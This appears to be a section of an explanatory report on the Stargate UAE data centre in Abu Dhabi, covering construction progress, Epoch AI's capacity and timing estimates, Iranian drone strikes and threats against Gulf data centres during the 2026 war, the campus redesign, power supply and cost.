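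CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) found no evidence in the rule that these dealings had influenced the Commerce Department, but this is weak evidence because a regulation would be unlikely to mention such a motive. The order of events doesn't prove a quid pro quo either, because the UAE had been seeking American chips since the Biden years and the administration had strategic reasons to agree. Senate Democrats have called for hearings on whether the investments affected decisions about chips and arms sales.

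## How much has been built, and what did the Iran war change?

In May 2025 OpenAI expected the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to go live in 2026. By early December 2026, with less than four weeks left in the year, neither OpenAI nor G42 appeared to have announced an opening. Two buildings were partly finished in November 2025, but there is little public evidence of what has happened on the site since. The Iran war seems to have changed the plans for the larger UAE–US AI Campus much more than those for Stargate UAE.

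### Construction so far

Builders began clearing land for the first two buildings around 9 June 2025, according to Epoch AI, less than three weeks after the announcement. The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reported that by October, Khazna, the G42 subsidiary developing the site, had bought all the equipment with long delivery times and received its first mechanical systems. A satellite image from 16 November showed both buildings partly constructed and no clear sign of any others.

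In early December 2025 Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund Mubadala, told a conference that more than 5,000 people were working on the site. He expected the first 200 MW to be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. In October a G42 executive had predicted a later date, the end of 2026, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *From Oil to AI*. The third quarter passed without an announced opening, but the original promise was only "2026", so the project is not yet late by that standard.

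Meanwhile, the official figure for the campus's capacity in 2026 more than doubled. The UAE's ambassador to Washington had promised 200 MW (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). In June 2026, after Al Mubarak met the US commerce secretary, the UAE Embassy wrote in *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026) that the campus's "first 500MW" would be online by the end of the year, but did not explain the increase.

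Counting power differently would explain only part of the gap between 200 MW and 500 MW. The 200 MW may be IT power, the electricity available to the computers, without cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that overheads add 20% to 40%, which would bring the total to 280 MW at most. The other 220 MW could belong to other companies on the campus, since G42 was in advanced talks with Google and Microsoft, among others, in October 2025 (Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025)). But any building started after that would have to go up much faster than the first two. In September 2026 Reuters still gave 200 MW as the capacity due this year, and that is the safer figure.

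There are two hints of progress since the spring, though neither is specific to the site. An article on the UAE Embassy's website says advanced American AI chips arrived in the country in May 2026. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a pilot project helping Abu Dhabi officials check permit applications runs OpenAI's models on chips inside the UAE. Those chips could be at Stargate UAE, but they could just as well be in an older data centre.

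### What Epoch AI's estimates rest on

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes the most detailed independent estimates. When a satellite image is sharp enough, its researchers count the cooling units outside a building and measure their fans. From this, they estimate how much heat the building can remove, and therefore how much power its computers can use. Epoch AI reckons that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

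The researchers probably could not use this method in Abu Dhabi, because they list the site's type of cooling as unknown. The 200 MW figure therefore more likely comes from the companies than from an independent measurement. Epoch AI mainly adds a judgment about timing.

Epoch AI's page on the site, updated on 23 November 2026, shows no capacity running. This is weak evidence that none is running, because the latest high-resolution image on the page is a year old. The page probably shows zero only because Epoch AI expects the buildings to open on 1 December 2026, after the update. It could switch to 200 MW after that date without anyone having checked the site again.

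The December date relies heavily on a comparison with another data centre, in the emirate of Ajman, which is running more than a year late and is now due in December 2026. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman site but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expects both sites to finish together. If the Abu Dhabi builders have not caught up, the same comparison implies an opening between March and June 2027, or later if Ajman slips again. The November image was taken more than three months before the war, so it cannot show any delay the fighting caused.

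Epoch AI projects that the full gigawatt would provide eight times as much computing as the first 200 MW (equal to 2.02 million H100 chips, against 253,000) for five times the power. The difference comes from newer chips. The estimate implies that the later buildings will do about 75% more computing per megawatt than the first two.

Epoch AI's date of January 2028 for the full gigawatt looks optimistic. On its timeline, the first two buildings take about 18 months each to build, and the full gigawatt needs eight more of the same size. At that pace, the last building had to be started by about July 2026, when Emirati officials were already reconsidering the campus. There is no public evidence that it was. Khazna's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company aimed to finish the cluster within three years, or by October 2028.

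### The war reaches the data centres

The United States and Israel began their joint campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Another landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. According to *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026), Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power, and water damage from putting out fires.

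Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three "availability zones", physically separate groups of data centres, so that one accident cannot disable them all. The strikes took two of the three zones in its UAE region offline for more than 24 hours and disrupted banks, payment companies and ride-hailing apps (The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026)). Later in March, drone attacks disrupted Amazon's service in Bahrain again (Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026)). Amazon's services in the region had still not fully recovered in September.

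Around the start of April, Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets. The list included G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, four of the six partners in Stargate UAE, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai. Dubai's media office called the claim fake news, but a day later acknowledged that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of Oracle's building there.

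In a video threatening Stargate UAE on 3 April, an Iranian military spokesman, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, warned of "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iran's power plants. The fuller text quoted by w.media covers power plants, energy infrastructure and communications technology belonging to Israel and to companies in the region with American shareholders, though some headlines applied the phrase to the data centre alone. After the warning, the video cuts to a satellite image of the Stargate UAE site, with a caption about nothing staying hidden.

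A ceasefire followed within days. On 9 April, *Iran's Stargate Threat* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) argued that the threat was more than rhetoric because Iran had already struck commercial data centres. Those strikes are fair evidence that Iran is able and willing to attack, although this threat was conditional. There is no public report that Iran has hit Stargate UAE.

The site's location adds to the risk. Two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran targeted during the war. Missiles or drones aimed at the base could hit the data centre by accident, though the base's defences may also help protect it.

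### What the redesign changes

Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after the first attacks. A Reuters report on the review so far, carried by The Straits Times on 11 September, cited six unnamed people, including a US official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of the six said the 5 GW campus would probably become a network of data centres across the UAE instead of a single ten-square-mile site.

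The officials are also considering putting some facilities underground. Those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, could go inside mountains, which the UAE has in the north and north-east. Three sources said the redesign included drone and missile interceptors and electronic jamming. Another mentioned blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling. Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to being final, or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

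G42 told Reuters that work on the campus was progressing as planned, but that the specifics were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. OpenAI reported "good progress on the infrastructure and adoption priorities" in its work with the UAE. Neither reply contradicts the sources, because a company can truthfully report progress on the buildings it has started while the government redraws the plans for the rest.

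Splitting up the campus would limit how much a single attack could destroy. But each site would need its own power connection, cooling and fibre links, and the UAE would have more places to defend. Amazon's zones were already apart, and Iran disabled two of them in one morning, which suggests that separation is not enough by itself. This is probably why the redesign also includes air defences.

Spreading the chips across several sites would affect training more than inference. A small group of chips can answer each inference request, so that work splits easily between sites. Training a large model is harder to divide because the chips have to exchange data constantly and work best close together. Users would hardly notice the change, because Fujairah, on the far coast of the UAE, is only about 210 km from Abu Dhabi, a distance that adds or removes around two milliseconds on a round trip.

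Stargate UAE will probably stay where it is. Two of the sources expected the first phase to continue, with some modifications to protect it from aerial attack. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, confused two projects in the headline. The $30 billion is the price of the 1 GW Stargate cluster, but the UAE is likely to disperse only the rest of the campus.

Reuters uses "first phase" for the whole 1 GW cluster, but Al Mubarak used it for the first 200 MW, so it is unclear which the sources meant. If they meant only the 200 MW, the other 800 MW could still move. Builders had not visibly started on that part in November 2025, so moving it might waste little construction work.

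### Power

The companies' joint statement on the UAE president's website gives no breakdown of the nuclear, solar and gas power planned for the campus. The chips run day and night, so the campus would need batteries or a source other than solar after dark.

At full capacity, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). That is close to the entire output of the 5.6 GW Barakah plant, the country's only nuclear plant. Stargate UAE's part of the campus would use about 5% of current demand, and the first 200 MW would use about 1%. The UAE can probably supply the first buildings without much difficulty, but the full campus would require a large expansion of the country's power system.

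The war also puts the power supply at risk. Iran's April threat covered power plants across the region, and even a data centre with strong walls stops working when its electricity and backup fuel run out.

### Cost

The $30 billion price usually given for Stargate UAE comes from the UAE's AI minister, who in January 2026 put the construction cost above that amount, according to The Next Web. Epoch AI estimates $37.9 billion, using a general formula of about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities.

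The two figures may describe sites of different sizes. Epoch AI counts the gigawatt as IT power. If the minister meant power for the whole facility, including cooling, Epoch AI's typical cost would be $30 billion, almost exactly the official number, and the site would hold up to 30% fewer chips than Epoch AI projects. The minister is less likely to have counted only construction and left out the chips, because $30 billion would be two and a half times what Epoch AI allows for construction.

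In May 2025, Axios reported a much lower figure from an unnamed source, who expected $8 to $10 billion to go to Abu Dhabi. At Epoch AI's cost per megawatt, that would pay for 210 to 260 MW, so the source may have been describing little more than the first two buildings.

The war will probably push the cost up. The minister gave the $30 billion figure before the fighting began, and Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt everywhere, so neither figure includes interceptors or thicker concrete. Insurance could become expensive too. One analyst quoted by The Next Web asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. A single drone is unlikely to destroy ten large buildings, but Amazon's long recovery shows that a few drones can interrupt service for months.
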